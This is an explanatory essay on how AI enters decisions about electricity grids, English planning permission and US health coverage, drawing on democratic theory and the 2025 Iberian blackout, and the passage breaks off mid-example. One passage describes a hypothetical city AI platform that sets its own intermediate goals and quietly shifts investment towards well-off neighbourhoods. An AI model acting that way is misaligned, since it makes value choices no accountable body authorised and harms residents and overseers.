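# Governing AI decisions about energy, planning and health when they outpace democratic deliberation

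## Who decides about electricity, buildings and care, and where AI has entered

The public has a stake in how an electricity grid is run, who gets permission to build and which medical treatments an insurer or public programme will pay for. Legislatures write the basic rules for these decisions, and regulators, councils and courts apply them. Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) now forecasts demand for grid operators, drafts assessments of home extensions for council planners and screens requests for treatment. The governance problem arises because some of this work is done faster, or in greater volume, than officials, courts and legislatures can review.

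Democratic deliberation means public reasoning by citizens or their representatives, open to the people affected, before a binding choice. Review capacity means the number of decisions that people can examine properly in a given time. Software can raise review capacity by shortening the work that a proper examination takes. But if reviewers using the software sign off more cases and look less closely at each, review capacity only seems to rise.

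### Electricity grids

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, and the systems that keep them matched work at different speeds. Protective relays are the fastest. They measure current and voltage on a line and open a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. On high-voltage lines this commonly takes about a tenth of a second, and no person takes part. Engineers choose the settings in advance and study the records afterwards. Automatic generation control is a little slower. It sends power stations new output signals every few seconds to hold the system's frequency steady.

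Dispatch means deciding which power plants and other resources run, and at what output, to match demand. In the organised US electricity markets, software recalculates the cheapest workable combination about every five minutes, and control-room staff supervise it and can override it. Building the network takes far longer. According to *AI for the Grid*, by CSIS, a Washington policy institute, planning horizons for some infrastructure span decades, and the median time between requesting a grid connection and starting commercial operation has risen to about five years.

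Democratic authority over electricity applies mostly to the slower decisions. In the United States, the Federal Power Act puts interstate transmission and wholesale power markets under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose Senate-confirmed members also approve the mandatory reliability standards. State utility commissions, some of them elected, hold hearings on retail rates and often on new lines. Courts hear challenges to both federal and state commission decisions. A relay disconnects a line too quickly for a hearing, so the public's influence comes through standards and investment decisions made years earlier.

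AI has so far entered this chain mainly in planning. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 per cent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, while 23 per cent reported using it in daily operations such as load forecasting. The operators preferred to keep software in an advisory role for critical decisions.

### Planning permission

England is a useful example of the second chain because its government is testing AI on householder applications, which are requests to alter or extend a home. The application goes to the council, and neighbours may comment on it. A professional planning officer on the council's staff compares the proposal with national policy and with the local plan, which elected councillors adopted after public consultation. The officer then decides the case or makes a recommendation to a planning committee of councillors.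 The average householder application takes eight weeks, as Inside Housing reported in *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*, and such cases make up nearly 70 per cent of applications each year.

Planning committees decide few cases, as they did before AI arrived. MHCLG, the housing ministry, reports in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Town and Country Planning* (2026) regulations that officers made 96 per cent of decisions in the second quarter of 2024, up from 75 per cent in 2000.

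Since 31 October 2026, a national scheme of delegation has determined which planning applications officers decide and which can go to committee across England. Officers must now decide householder applications, most housing schemes of up to nine dwellings and a range of technical approvals. Neither public objections nor a councillor's request can send one of these cases to committee, according to *National Scheme Of Delegation*, a guide by the law firm Lester Aldridge (2026). Larger applications also start with an officer, and reach the committee only if a nominated officer and a nominated councillor agree that the case raises a significant planning matter or an economic, social or environmental issue significant to the area.

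Residents can still comment on applications and speak for three minutes if a case reaches committee, according to Maidstone Borough Council's *Planning changes coming into force from 31 October*. Councillors and parish councils have lost their power to call cases in. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, argued in *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* that this risks eroding the democratic role of committees. It wants a review in 2027, a year before the one the government has promised. MHCLG replies in effect that committees should concentrate on the proposals that matter most locally, and it requires councils to publish the reasons for each referral decision. Losing the call-in power probably most affects small but disputed schemes, since committees already spent most of their time on the largest or most controversial ones. These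 changes, which AI did not cause, mean that an AI tool for householder applications now assists the only person who decides them.

An applicant can appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal. The UK government's *National Planning Practice Guidance* gives the same right to an applicant whose council has missed its deadline. A planning inspector usually decides the appeal. Neighbours who dislike an approval can challenge it only in court, where a judge reviews whether the decision was lawful but not its merits.

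Courts can still check planning decisions. Mondaq's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 70* describes a 2026 High Court case about a plan for up to 140,000 square metres of employment space near Banbury. An inspector had dismissed the developer's appeal mainly because of traffic, although everyone accepted that the traffic was below the level at which national policy allows refusal on that ground. The judge ruled the dismissal unlawful. Nationally significant infrastructure projects follow a separate route to a minister. The same blog reports that in 2026 the average project of this kind spent 2.58 years in preparation before applying and then 5.31 months in public examination.

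Objectors and applicants also use AI. Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, reports a growing number of very long AI-written submissions that contain factual errors and do not declare AI use. The people who process these submissions increasingly use AI to summarise them. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles appeals, updated its guidance in September 2026. Parties must now state how they used AI and what checks they made, and a council or applicant that summarises representations with AI must still supply the originals. More AI-assisted participation can therefore use up review capacity on both sides of a case.

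### Health coverage and allocation

In health care, a clinician usually recommends a treatment first, but whether the patient gets it may depend on a payer. Prior authorization is an insurer's requirement that treatment be approved before it is given or paid for. US insurers use it widely for scans, costly drugs and planned surgery. The clinician's office sends a request with medical records, and the insurer's staff compare it with written coverage criteria. Any refusal on medical grounds normally comes from a doctor or other clinician working for the insurer. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people, and Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that deliver its benefits. Since January 2026, federal rules have given these plans seven calendar days to decide a standard request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one.

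A patient can appeal to the insurer and then, in most cases, to an independent reviewer. Medicare disputes can go on to an administrative law judge and eventually a federal court.

Congress sets the outline of what Medicare covers, and the agency that runs the programme takes public comment before it settles national coverage policy for particular treatments. State insurance regulators and the courts oversee private plans, but an insurer can write its own coverage criteria without a public hearing. Democratic authority is therefore weaker here than in a planning department that applies a plan its councillors adopted.

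Publicly funded systems ration more openly in some respects. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) consults before recommending which new medicines the health service must fund. In the United States, the national transplant network similarly adopts its policies for allocating donor organs after public comment. Those policies took years of public debate, but software applies them in moments to rank the waiting patients for each organ. The surgeon then accepts or declines the offer.

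### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

Outsiders can check some kinds of software in these chains far more easily than others. Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that people wrote. For example, a simple relay trips when current passes a set value, so anyone who knows the setting can predict what it will do.

Machine-learning systems learn patterns from data. A load-forecasting model, for example, uses past demand and weather to learn to predict how much electricity a region will use tomorrow. No engineer writes the rule it learns, so a regulator has to find out how the model behaves largely by testing it. The language models that summarise planning files are also machine-learning systems.

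An AI agent is given a goal and plans how to reach it. It takes a step, often by operating other software, then examines the result and chooses the next step. A tool that runs a set sequence of checks is not an agent in this sense, even if a language model performs every check.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), quotes the definition of AI in US federal law. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people define. A system that forecasts the weather and one that automatically cuts power could both qualify, so the legal label does little to show who decides.

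The technical differences help explain why Stewart and colleagues advise human supervision for an AI that controls a transmission breaker, even though relays have opened breakers without human approval for over a century. They are concerned about predictability, because models trained on historical data may fail when grid conditions change, and the industry has no standard way to test an AI system for safety in every scenario. In the same study, they expect some decisions, such as isolating a fault, to move to AI in local devices that respond in under a second, which is too fast for anyone to supervise each decision.

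### A ladder of machine authority

Five levels are enough to describe how much the AI systems in these fields are allowed to do, which is a separate question from how they work.

| Rung | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies facts, forecasts or summaries | Forms a judgement and decides |
| Recommends | Proposes or ranks options | Chooses among them or rejects them |
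| Drafts for approval | Prepares the decision or its written reasons | Accepts, edits or refuses the draft |
| Acts unless stopped | Carries out the action | Watches and may intervene |
| Acts alone | Carries out the action before anyone could intervene | Sets the limits beforehand and reviews afterwards |

California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports. Stewart and colleagues describe it as support for operators, and it belongs on the first rung. PlanAssist, which Larter and Thacker (2026) present in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* for Google DeepMind, drafts assessments of householder applications for English planning officers, who must approve each one before a decision. In Medicare's WISeR trial, contractors use AI to screen requests for selected services. The trial is on the second rung for refusals, because a licensed clinician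 must make them.

Full autonomy is rare in planning permission and in coverage denials. Even enthusiastic adopters describe their tools modestly. In New South Wales, Blacktown City Council's planning assistant answers residents' questions around the clock, but the mayor stressed that it does not replace the council's decision-making, as IDM reported in *Blacktown Council deploys AI assistant for Development Applications*. In grids, however, automatic action is old and normal. Automatic generation control acts unless an operator suspends it, and relays act without one. The new prospect is that learned models will take over work that fixed rules now do.

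On the top two rungs, decisions are automated, meaning that software determines the outcome and no person judges the individual case before the decision takes effect. The lower three are decision support, in which software recommends, ranks or drafts while a person remains the formal decision-maker. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors, can leave that person with full legal authority but little actual influence on the result.

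The main safeguards apply at different points on the ladder. Human approval requires a named person to accept a machine's proposal before it takes effect, which keeps the system on the third rung or below. Advance limits restrict what a system may do without approval, and they are the main safeguard where software acts too fast for a person to approve each action. A staged rollout introduces a system in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before, so a tool might spend a year drafting before anyone lets it act.

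Two further terms concern what happens after a decision. Reversibility is how far people can undo a decision and its effects, and how much money, effort and time that takes. A grid operator can often reconnect a power line within minutes, but a patient wrongly refused care may not recover the months lost. Contestation means challenging a decision, or the system behind it, before someone with the power to change it, as in a planning appeal.

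The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they have certain listed uses, and it sets requirements for their testing, oversight and record-keeping. The list includes safety components in electricity supply and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services, including health care, but it does not mention planning permission.

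## What it means for decisions to outpace deliberation

People who say that AI decides too fast for democracy may be referring to any of three problems. The problems have different causes, and solving one may not solve the others.

### Speed of action, volume and speed of adoption

Speed of action is a problem when a decision takes effect before anyone can intervene. A protective relay, for example, opens a circuit breaker before any operator could stop it. Volume is a problem when there are too many decisions to review, even if each one could wait. Speed of adoption is a problem when an agency or company introduces or changes the system itself before lawmakers have considered whether it should do so.

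A system can have one of these problems without the others. The relay acts almost instantly, but regulators and engineers have had decades to argue about its settings. A request for prior authorization can wait for days, so a reviewer has time to read any one request properly, but perhaps not all of them. An AI tool that drafts planning reports leaves every decision with an officer, yet it could become the normal way to assess home extensions before any elected council had debated it. Hiring more reviewers would not help with the relay's speed, and councils could take up the drafting tool just as quickly if an officer had to approve every draft.

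In January 2026 the US defence department issued a directive requiring the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release, about half the time an average householder planning application takes in England. In *The 30-Day problem*, a student's post for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Enow connects the directive to a wider fear that authoritarian governments can adopt AI without debate, while democracies have to work through privacy law, procurement rules and legislative oversight.

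Enow thinks democracies can move faster and keep those checks. Elected representatives could set broad parameters and let expert bodies make technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. The Pentagon's directive leaves existing law and congressional oversight in place. But the post gives examples and no measurements, so it does not show that experts working at this pace would catch the problems a slower process catches. Waiting also has a drawback, because a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

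### What 20 reviewers can do with 10,000 decisions

Volume is the easiest of these problems to put into numbers. Suppose an insurer's software produces 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes 10 minutes. A reviewer who works 7.5 hours has 450 minutes. The insurer therefore needs

10,000 decisions × 10 minutes ÷ 450 minutes per reviewer ≈ 222 reviewers.

If it employs 20 reviewers, they can properly examine 900 cases a day, or 9 per cent. If they divide their time equally among all the cases, each gets 54 seconds, which is enough to read a summary and click a button. These figures are invented, and generous, since they allow for no breaks, meetings or unusually hard files. Automation bias is a danger even for reviewers with plenty of time, and these reviewers would have little besides the machine's output to go on.

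The insurer could insist on 10 minutes for every case and let the rest wait. The queue would then grow by 9,100 cases a day. The team would reach the last of the first day's cases on the twelfth working day, well past the seven calendar days that Medicare Advantage plans have to decide a standard request. After one working week, the backlog would be about 50 days of work for the whole team.

Sampling is more practical. If 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong, there are 200 wrong decisions a day. A random sample of 900 would contain about 18 of them and let the insurer estimate the error rate to within roughly one percentage point, which is good evidence about how the system behaves. But about 182 wrong decisions would still go out unreviewed that day, so sampling does little for the people who receive them.

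Reviewers can also concentrate on the decisions most likely to do harm. If 8 per cent of the 10,000 are refusals, 20 people can examine all 800 and still have time for 100 approvals. This makes sense in prior authorization, where a wrongful refusal may leave a patient without treatment for months. It works less well in planning, because an approval can harm the neighbours, who have no right to appeal on the merits.

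Better software might reduce the work in each review, but for 20 people to cover every case, it would have to cut the reviewer's time per case by 91 per cent, from 10 minutes to 54 seconds. Whether 54 seconds still amounts to a review depends on what the reviewer can check independently. A tool that finds the relevant page of a medical record saves time without replacing anyone's judgement. If it also interprets the page, the reviewer may be relying on one machine output to approve another.

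### Social acceleration

Social theorists worried about the pace of democratic politics long before AI was used to draft planning reports. Rosa and Lussault (2014), in *What are the effects of the acceleration of social rhythms?*, debated how far the problem extends. Hartmut Rosa, a German sociologist, argues that technology, the economy and social life have accelerated so much that democracy no longer sets the pace of change. Citizens need time to work out together what they want, and by the time they have, markets and new technologies have changed the situation and governments can only react. Rosa adds that the mismatch grows as the world becomes more complex, because democratic decisions then take longer.

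Rosa does not think people can simply choose to slow down. In his view, modern capitalist societies have to grow, accelerate and innovate every year just to maintain their institutions, even when many of their members would prefer a slower life (Torres and Rosa, 2021).

The political theorist William Scheuerman applies a similar analysis to law in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), borrowing Rosa's distinction between faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of everyday life. People who write constitutions try to bind governments for a long and indefinite future, but rapid social change makes their predictions outdated. Because formal amendment is slow, a constitution tends to adapt by other routes, which involve less public participation. Scheuerman worries that speed gives these less democratic routes an advantage.

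A faster world also shifts power towards the executive, which was designed to act quickly, while legislatures and courts were designed to deliberate, according to SAU Tech Bookstore's summary of Scheuerman's later book. This part of the theory probably applies most directly to AI adoption, since ministries, agencies and regulated companies buy the software and legislatures usually hear about it afterwards.

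Other scholars doubt that acceleration explains so much. Michel Lussault, the French geographer in the 2014 exchange, accepts that digital life is expanding rapidly, but he finds that speeds vary greatly within society and notes that the race for pure speed in physical travel seems to have ended. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, Van Kersbergen credits the theory with a rich account of high-speed society but says it lacks causal and empirical precision.

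The most useful reply comes from Saward (2015), who argues in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* that speed need not mean a loss of political control. Governments can sometimes regulate fast-moving investment decisions quite effectively, yet they have struggled badly with global warming, which develops over decades. Saward also argues that democracies can build delay into their procedures. A parliament can send a bill to a specialist committee, pause for public comment or require a pilot project. The pace of adoption is therefore at least partly a political choice, because someone with authority decides, for example, that an agency should deploy a system within 30 days.

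### Algocracy

The legal philosopher John Danaher worries instead about algocracy. *The Threat of Algocracy* uses the word for a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and constrain what people in the system can do. The term can cover software with any level of authority, including a tool that only supplies information, and does not imply that machines have seized power or that no human is involved.

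Danaher argues that increasing reliance on algocratic systems threatens legitimacy because it limits people's participation in decision-making procedures and their understanding of them. He holds that legitimate procedures must allow both.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. Software stores each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products end up side by side, and workers cannot find anything unless an algorithm plots their route. They understand that the purpose is efficiency, and may well approve of it, but they cannot follow how the system works. Danaher fears that a series of individually sensible purchases could make public decision-making just as hard to follow.

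Danaher treats speed mainly as an attraction of algocratic systems. Governments adopt the systems for their speed and accuracy, and then find that they no longer understand them. He worries that nobody can explain the systems and that the public cannot examine or question how they work, and he would worry just as much if they were slow. He counts smart electricity grids among the benefits of such systems, because they help renewable energy work efficiently, and he argues that these benefits weigh heavily against simply resisting the technology.

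### Does a system that outpaces deliberation lack authority?

The democratic objection to fast systems can be set out in four steps:

1. A choice that binds the public needs authorisation from the people it binds.
2. People can authorise a choice only if they have time to understand it and object to it.
3. The system makes its choices without leaving people that time.
4. Therefore the system's choices lack democratic authority.

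The conclusion follows only if "choice" means the same thing throughout. A relay opens too quickly for anyone to object, but hardly anyone thinks that each opening needs public authorisation. The standards that govern relays do need it, and the public's representatives had years to consider them. The argument therefore works only against a choice that needed authorisation and took effect before anyone could consider it. Most disputes about particular systems depend on whether the system contains such a choice.

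Pure instrumentalists, as Danaher describes them, don't accept that binding choices need authorisation. They consider a procedure legitimate if it produces good results, so they could endorse an unauthorised system that approved the right treatments and maintained the electricity supply. Danaher objects that results alone could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made trials more accurate. He also rejects the view that only the procedure matters, since a respectful procedure that reliably produces bad decisions is hard to defend. On his mixed view, missing authorisation counts against a system, but better outcomes may partly make up for it. The fourth step would then be too strong, because an unauthorised system would have less authority, but not necessarily none.

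Majority approval may also not be enough. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from an American legal tradition in which courts generally defer to legislatures but scrutinise laws more closely when the political process has failed a minority. AI systems can reproduce that failure, for example when their training data leave out a group. A legislature might debate such a system at length and still neglect the people the system treats worst.

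Deliberation requires understanding as well as time. A council could spend a year discussing a model and learn nothing useful if the vendor treated its workings as a trade secret. Danaher considers a tax authority that tells citizens only that its software finds likely evaders. He thinks this is too little, because citizens must be able to scrutinise and argue about the factors the software uses, though they do not need to follow every calculation. This seems a reasonable standard for planning and health coverage as well.

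The claim that the system leaves no time for deliberation is plainly true of some individual actions but rarely true of the rules behind them. A high volume of decisions still leaves time to consider the rules, but too few people to check whether the software is applying them. Fast adoption gives the claim its strongest support, because the rules themselves may change before anyone outside the organisation has seen them.

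### Delegation and its limits

Democracies authorise rules and officials but have never asked the public to approve each official act. English planning officers already made nearly all planning decisions before the new AI tools arrived. If a council can delegate a decision to an unelected officer, it is fair to ask why delegating it to software should be different.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts a history that partly supports this objection. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 because courts and legislatures could not deal with railway rates quickly or expertly enough. But in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not set future rates, because Congress had not expressly given it that power. Congress granted the power in laws of 1906 and 1910. Creating an expert body had not been enough to authorise everything it might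 do in pursuit of its purpose.

A West Virginia health care case raises the same issue about software. Katyal describes a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities whose funding under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. A federal district court agreed that the process violated her rights, because the vendor disclosed neither the factors in the algorithm nor an individual reason for the result. Legislators had authorised Medicaid, but this did not mean that anyone accountable had considered the factors that cut her budget. The algorithm's speed had little to do with the problem, since the same figure would have been just as objectionable if it had taken a month to produce.

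The delegation objection therefore holds when software applies a rule that an accountable body has settled, but not when the software or the company that designed it supplies an important part of the rule.

### Why automatic grid protection is acceptable

Relays act without human intervention, at the highest level of automation, yet almost nobody considers them undemocratic. Anyone who argues that speed destroys authority in general has to explain why people accept relays.

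Protective relays can acceptably disconnect a power line without human approval, for reasons that have little to do with their speed. People broadly agree on what a relay is for, engineers can state its settings in advance, and an operator can often restore the line soon afterwards. Waiting for approval would also defeat the relay's purpose, since a fault can destroy equipment or injure someone before a person has read the alarm.

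Some equally fast actions are harder to justify this way. When supply runs short, an automatic scheme may have to disconnect some customers within seconds to save the rest of the network. Somebody must decide which districts lose power first and how to protect hospitals or people who rely on medical equipment at home. Those priorities determine who bears the burden, and there is usually time to debate them before the emergency. If a learned model chose the districts itself, its speed would matter more, because nobody could correct an unexpected priority until customers had already lost power.

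### Delay also harms people

A slow process can harm the people waiting for a decision. Someone who needs a home waits while a council considers objections from people who already have one, and a patient may get worse while a request sits in a queue. They have no more chance to authorise the delay than people subject to a fast system have to authorise its decisions. A backlog is also a form of rationing, and in the example of the 20 reviewers it would arise without any official deciding that patients should wait more than two weeks.

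In Caputo's example, the US government took three years to revise one number in its air pollution standard for fine particles. It had to process 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation, although the law requires a concise general statement. Caputo uses the term "scrutability tax" for the total time, money and defensive paperwork that such procedures require from government and the public. The long procedure did not clearly improve public understanding, since few citizens will read 200 pages about one number.

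The length of a procedure is a poor measure of how democratic it is. But the harm of waiting justifies a faster process only if it produces acceptable decisions. A wrong refusal after ten seconds may leave a patient worse off than a correct approval after a week. A backlog of individual cases also doesn't justify rushing the debate about the system that will clear it. A legislature could spend six months on the rules and then allow individual cases to be decided in minutes.

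### The scrutable state

AI might also give overseers some of the speed it gives officials. Caputo makes this case for US administrative law, the law governing how public agencies act. Governments need expertise to manage complicated technology, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. Justice John Paul Stevens acknowledged the problem when the Supreme Court was deliberating over a technical dispute about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

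Caputo uses "scrutability" to mean how easily outsiders can understand official action, including the evidence and trade-offs behind a decision and who is responsible for it. He thinks the Supreme Court has tried in recent rulings to restore scrutability by moving power towards courts, Congress and the President, and has weakened expert government in the process. AI could help restore scrutability without weakening expert government if it helped overseers search large records and find the assumptions a conclusion depends on. US agencies already report 3,611 uses of AI, including 445 that the government classes as high-impact, so his question about how to oversee them is practical.

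His proposals would extend agencies' existing kinds of duties to AI. Each system would have a dossier recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an agency changed a model enough to amend the rule the model applies, the change would need a new public process, which would directly address one form of fast adoption. Courts would defer to an agency if it had audited its systems against set standards, and no longer simply because it was expert. One evaluation of a system could support oversight of many decisions, so the cost of oversight need not rise as fast as the number of cases.

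This is a serious answer to the problem of volume, but it applies better to systems than to individuals. Like the sample of 900 cases, an audit can show that a system is usually right without identifying the patient whose request it got wrong. Caputo says agencies could build the basic arrangement with current technology, although it would need legal safeguards and testing in each field. He suggests, more speculatively, that AI might eventually let courts verify the substance of an agency's reasoning.

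Danaher doubts that review can solve the problem, because some models may be impossible for people to interpret, and citizens and judges will usually depend on experts to explain the rest. He fears that this dependence would replace rule by algorithm with epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. He also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant, but most people would have to rely on someone else to design it. Some proposals go further and would have AI representatives deliberate for citizens at machine speed, which raises the same issue of who controls the representatives.

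Caputo could reply that courts and legislatures already depend on experts, and that a tool that lets them question those experts more closely would still be an improvement. That seems right if overseers can choose and test their own tools. If the agency supplies both the decision and the software that explains it, the public gains much less. Easier participation can also add to officials' workload, as English planners have found with long AI-written submissions.

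### A test for particular systems

Given the arguments about authority, delegation and delay, a reader can ask of any system whether a value choice has been made that no accountable body has considered.

A value choice settles whose interests count for more when they conflict. Examples include how much pollution to accept for cheaper electricity and how many necessary treatments an insurer may wrongly delay in order to catch unnecessary ones. Predicting tomorrow's demand for power is mostly technical, but deciding how much spare capacity to hold in case the prediction is wrong involves both cost and risk to customers. A body is accountable if the public can remove it, or if people can appeal its decisions to someone who has the power to change them. It has considered a value choice only if it saw the trade-off in terms it could understand while it was still free to reject it. Signing a software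 contract that leaves the trade-off in a technical annex would not normally count.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, explains why reviewing outputs may not be enough to find such choices. He imagines a city that adopts one AI platform for traffic, energy, policing and budgets, then lets it set its own intermediate goals. Investment gradually moves towards neighbourhoods that already do well, although the platform works as designed and no single decision looks like a mistake. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, which an engineer can correct, from political errors, such as failing to decide how to weigh equity against efficiency. Only someone with political authority should make that decision. The city is hypothetical, and no English council or US insurer described so far has given software that much freedom.

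An ordinary relay passes this test because regulators approved the standards that contain the relevant trade-offs. The West Virginia algorithm fails because nobody outside the vendor could tell which factors had reduced the woman's budget. PlanAssist, the tool that drafts assessments for English planning officers, is harder to judge. Elected councillors adopted the local plan it draws on, and an officer has to approve the draft. But planning policies often conflict, for instance when an extension gives a family more room and takes light from the house next door. When the draft settles such a conflict, an accountable person has considered it only if the officer notices. Otherwise the software has in effect made the choice, even though the officer's name is on the decision.

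Whether decisions outpace deliberation can change while a system is in use. Suppose an insurer's model sends treatment requests to a clinician when it rates the evidence for the treatment as weak, and an update raises the standard of evidence for older patients. Even if the insurer's published coverage criteria stayed the same, someone accountable would still need to consider the new standard before the update took effect.

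## Setting limits in advance: AI in the control of electricity grids

An electricity grid can collapse before an operator can work out why an alarm is sounding, so its automatic equipment has to work within limits set in advance. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is a useful test of such limits, because the grid failed even though much of the equipment followed its settings.

### The Iberian blackout, second by second

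Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. AI did not cause it. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the collapse to several interacting problems, most of them in voltage control.

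Frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls when customers use more power than generators supply. Voltage depends more on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. If too little of this equipment is running, the voltage rises, and relays begin disconnecting equipment to prevent damage.

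Operators had time to act earlier that day. Power and voltage swung across the grid in two episodes between 12:03 and 12:22. Control-room staff reduced exports to France, connected more lines in southern Spain and changed the operating mode of a direct-current link to France. These measures calmed the swings but also raised the voltage, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which follows the panel's factual report of October 2025. At 12:32 the voltage on the main 400-kilovolt network was still below 420 kilovolts, within its permitted range.

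| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar generators supplying 208 megawatts (MW) disconnected, and net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in the Granada region tripped, which removed 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16.5 to 12:33:16.8 | Solar plants in the Badajoz area supplying about 725 MW disconnected |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18.0 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces supplying about 930 MW disconnected |
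| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid, and automatic equipment started disconnecting customers |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco tripped |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped |
| 12:33:24.0 | The direct-current link to France tripped and the system collapsed |

The collapse came 27 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped and 7.5 seconds after the first disconnection near Badajoz. Some of the lost generators had been absorbing reactive power, so their disconnection raised the voltage further, which caused more generators to disconnect.

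Spain's shunt reactors could have helped, because they lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. But staff had to switch them by hand, and had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E found that staff could not have connected the rest in time. pv magazine reported that operators also could not see, in real time, the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators supplied. Human control of the reactors was part of the problem, and requiring approval for each switching action would have slowed the response further.

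### Limits that worked as planned and still failed

Spain and Portugal had emergency plans for automatic load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the network. Modern Power Systems traces these plans to a 2017 EU regulation. In continental Europe, the regulation requires automatic disconnection to start when frequency falls to 49 hertz. By 48 hertz, the plan must be able to disconnect about 45 per cent of total demand, in several steps. Officials and engineers therefore settled the main numbers years before anyone needed them.

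ENTSO-E (2025) reported in its first account of the incident that the frequency had dropped to 48.0 hertz by 12:33:21. The plans were running by then but could not stop the collapse. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, said its defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this type. Load shedding corrects a shortage of generation, but in April 2025 excessive voltage was causing the shortage. Disconnecting customers does not lower the voltage and can raise it, because lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power.

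Other limits were poorly coordinated. Portugal kept its 400-kilovolt network at or below 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. Generators in Spain could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The grid could therefore be within its permitted range and almost at the voltage where power plants would disconnect. ENTSO-E also found that many generators' protection settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. A setting that protects one plant's equipment can endanger everyone else on the grid if hundreds of plants disconnect together.

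Even a perfectly enforced limit does not help much if it was written for a different emergency. People need to revise limits after failures, which takes far longer than the failures themselves. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists 16 meetings of the expert panel before the panel published its final report, nearly 11 months after the blackout. The panel made 17 recommendations and called for defence plans that can handle fast changes in voltage.

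Companies were also slow to supply the records the investigation needed. Modern Power Systems reports that the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies. In October 2025 the panel still did not know what had caused most of the trips in the last group of generators. If a learned model had been controlling some of those plants, investigators would also have needed records of its version, the measurements it received and the commands it sent.

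### What people have to decide beforehand

Suppose a grid operator wants a learned model to control a group of large batteries. The operator would have to decide which actions the model may take. It would obviously let the model charge and discharge the batteries, but it might forbid the model to open transmission lines, change relay settings or disconnect customers, even if those actions would sometimes help.

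Each permitted action would also need an operating range, such as a highest output and a lowest level of stored energy, and a limit on how fast output can change. ENTSO-E found that some Spanish generators could change output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching a piece of grid equipment on or off. Batteries would need a limit as a group as well as individually. If ten batteries could each change output by 50 MW, the model could shift 500 MW at once without breaking any single battery's limit.

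The operator then has to decide when the model must hand back control, for example when a sensor fails or when grid conditions move outside those in which engineers tested the model. Handing control to a person works only if they have time to understand the situation. In the last seconds of the Iberian blackout, someone who had just received control of the batteries could have done almost nothing with them. On that timescale a simpler automatic rule has to take over, and people can resume control once the grid is stable.

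Setting some of these numbers also involves value choices. Lowering the maximum allowed voltage leaves a wider margin before generators disconnect, but staying below it may require new equipment, paid for through customers' bills. Engineers can calculate how much a wider margin would reduce the risk of a blackout, but a regulator or legislature should decide whether the reduction is worth the price.

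### Who loses power first

The order in which customers lose power is the clearest value choice in these plans. During the Iberian blackout, the Spanish system disconnected pumps and then customers on local distribution networks, while the Portuguese system disconnected pumps, industrial consumers and local customers. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a post on a Spanish legal blog, reproduces the part of ENTSO-E's final report that gives these details. Choosing among homes, shops and public buildings is much harder than disconnecting pumps or large factories. The pumps store energy by moving water uphill, and stopping them for an hour harms hardly anyone. Large factories can often agree to interruptions in exchange for cheaper power.

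When utilities cut power during a shortage, they usually try to spare circuits that serve hospitals. But the same circuit can serve thousands of homes, which then keep their power because of where they are, so other districts bear more of the cuts. A mistake on the list of protected sites can also make a shortage worse. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, utilities cut power to some natural gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which reduced the fuel available to power stations.

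Software that minimises the cost of an outage would still need someone to define cost. Take two districts that each use 100 MW. A survey finds that customers in the richer district would pay €10,000 to avoid losing a megawatt-hour of electricity, while those in the poorer district would pay €6,000. The grid has to shed 100 MW for an hour. The estimated costs are

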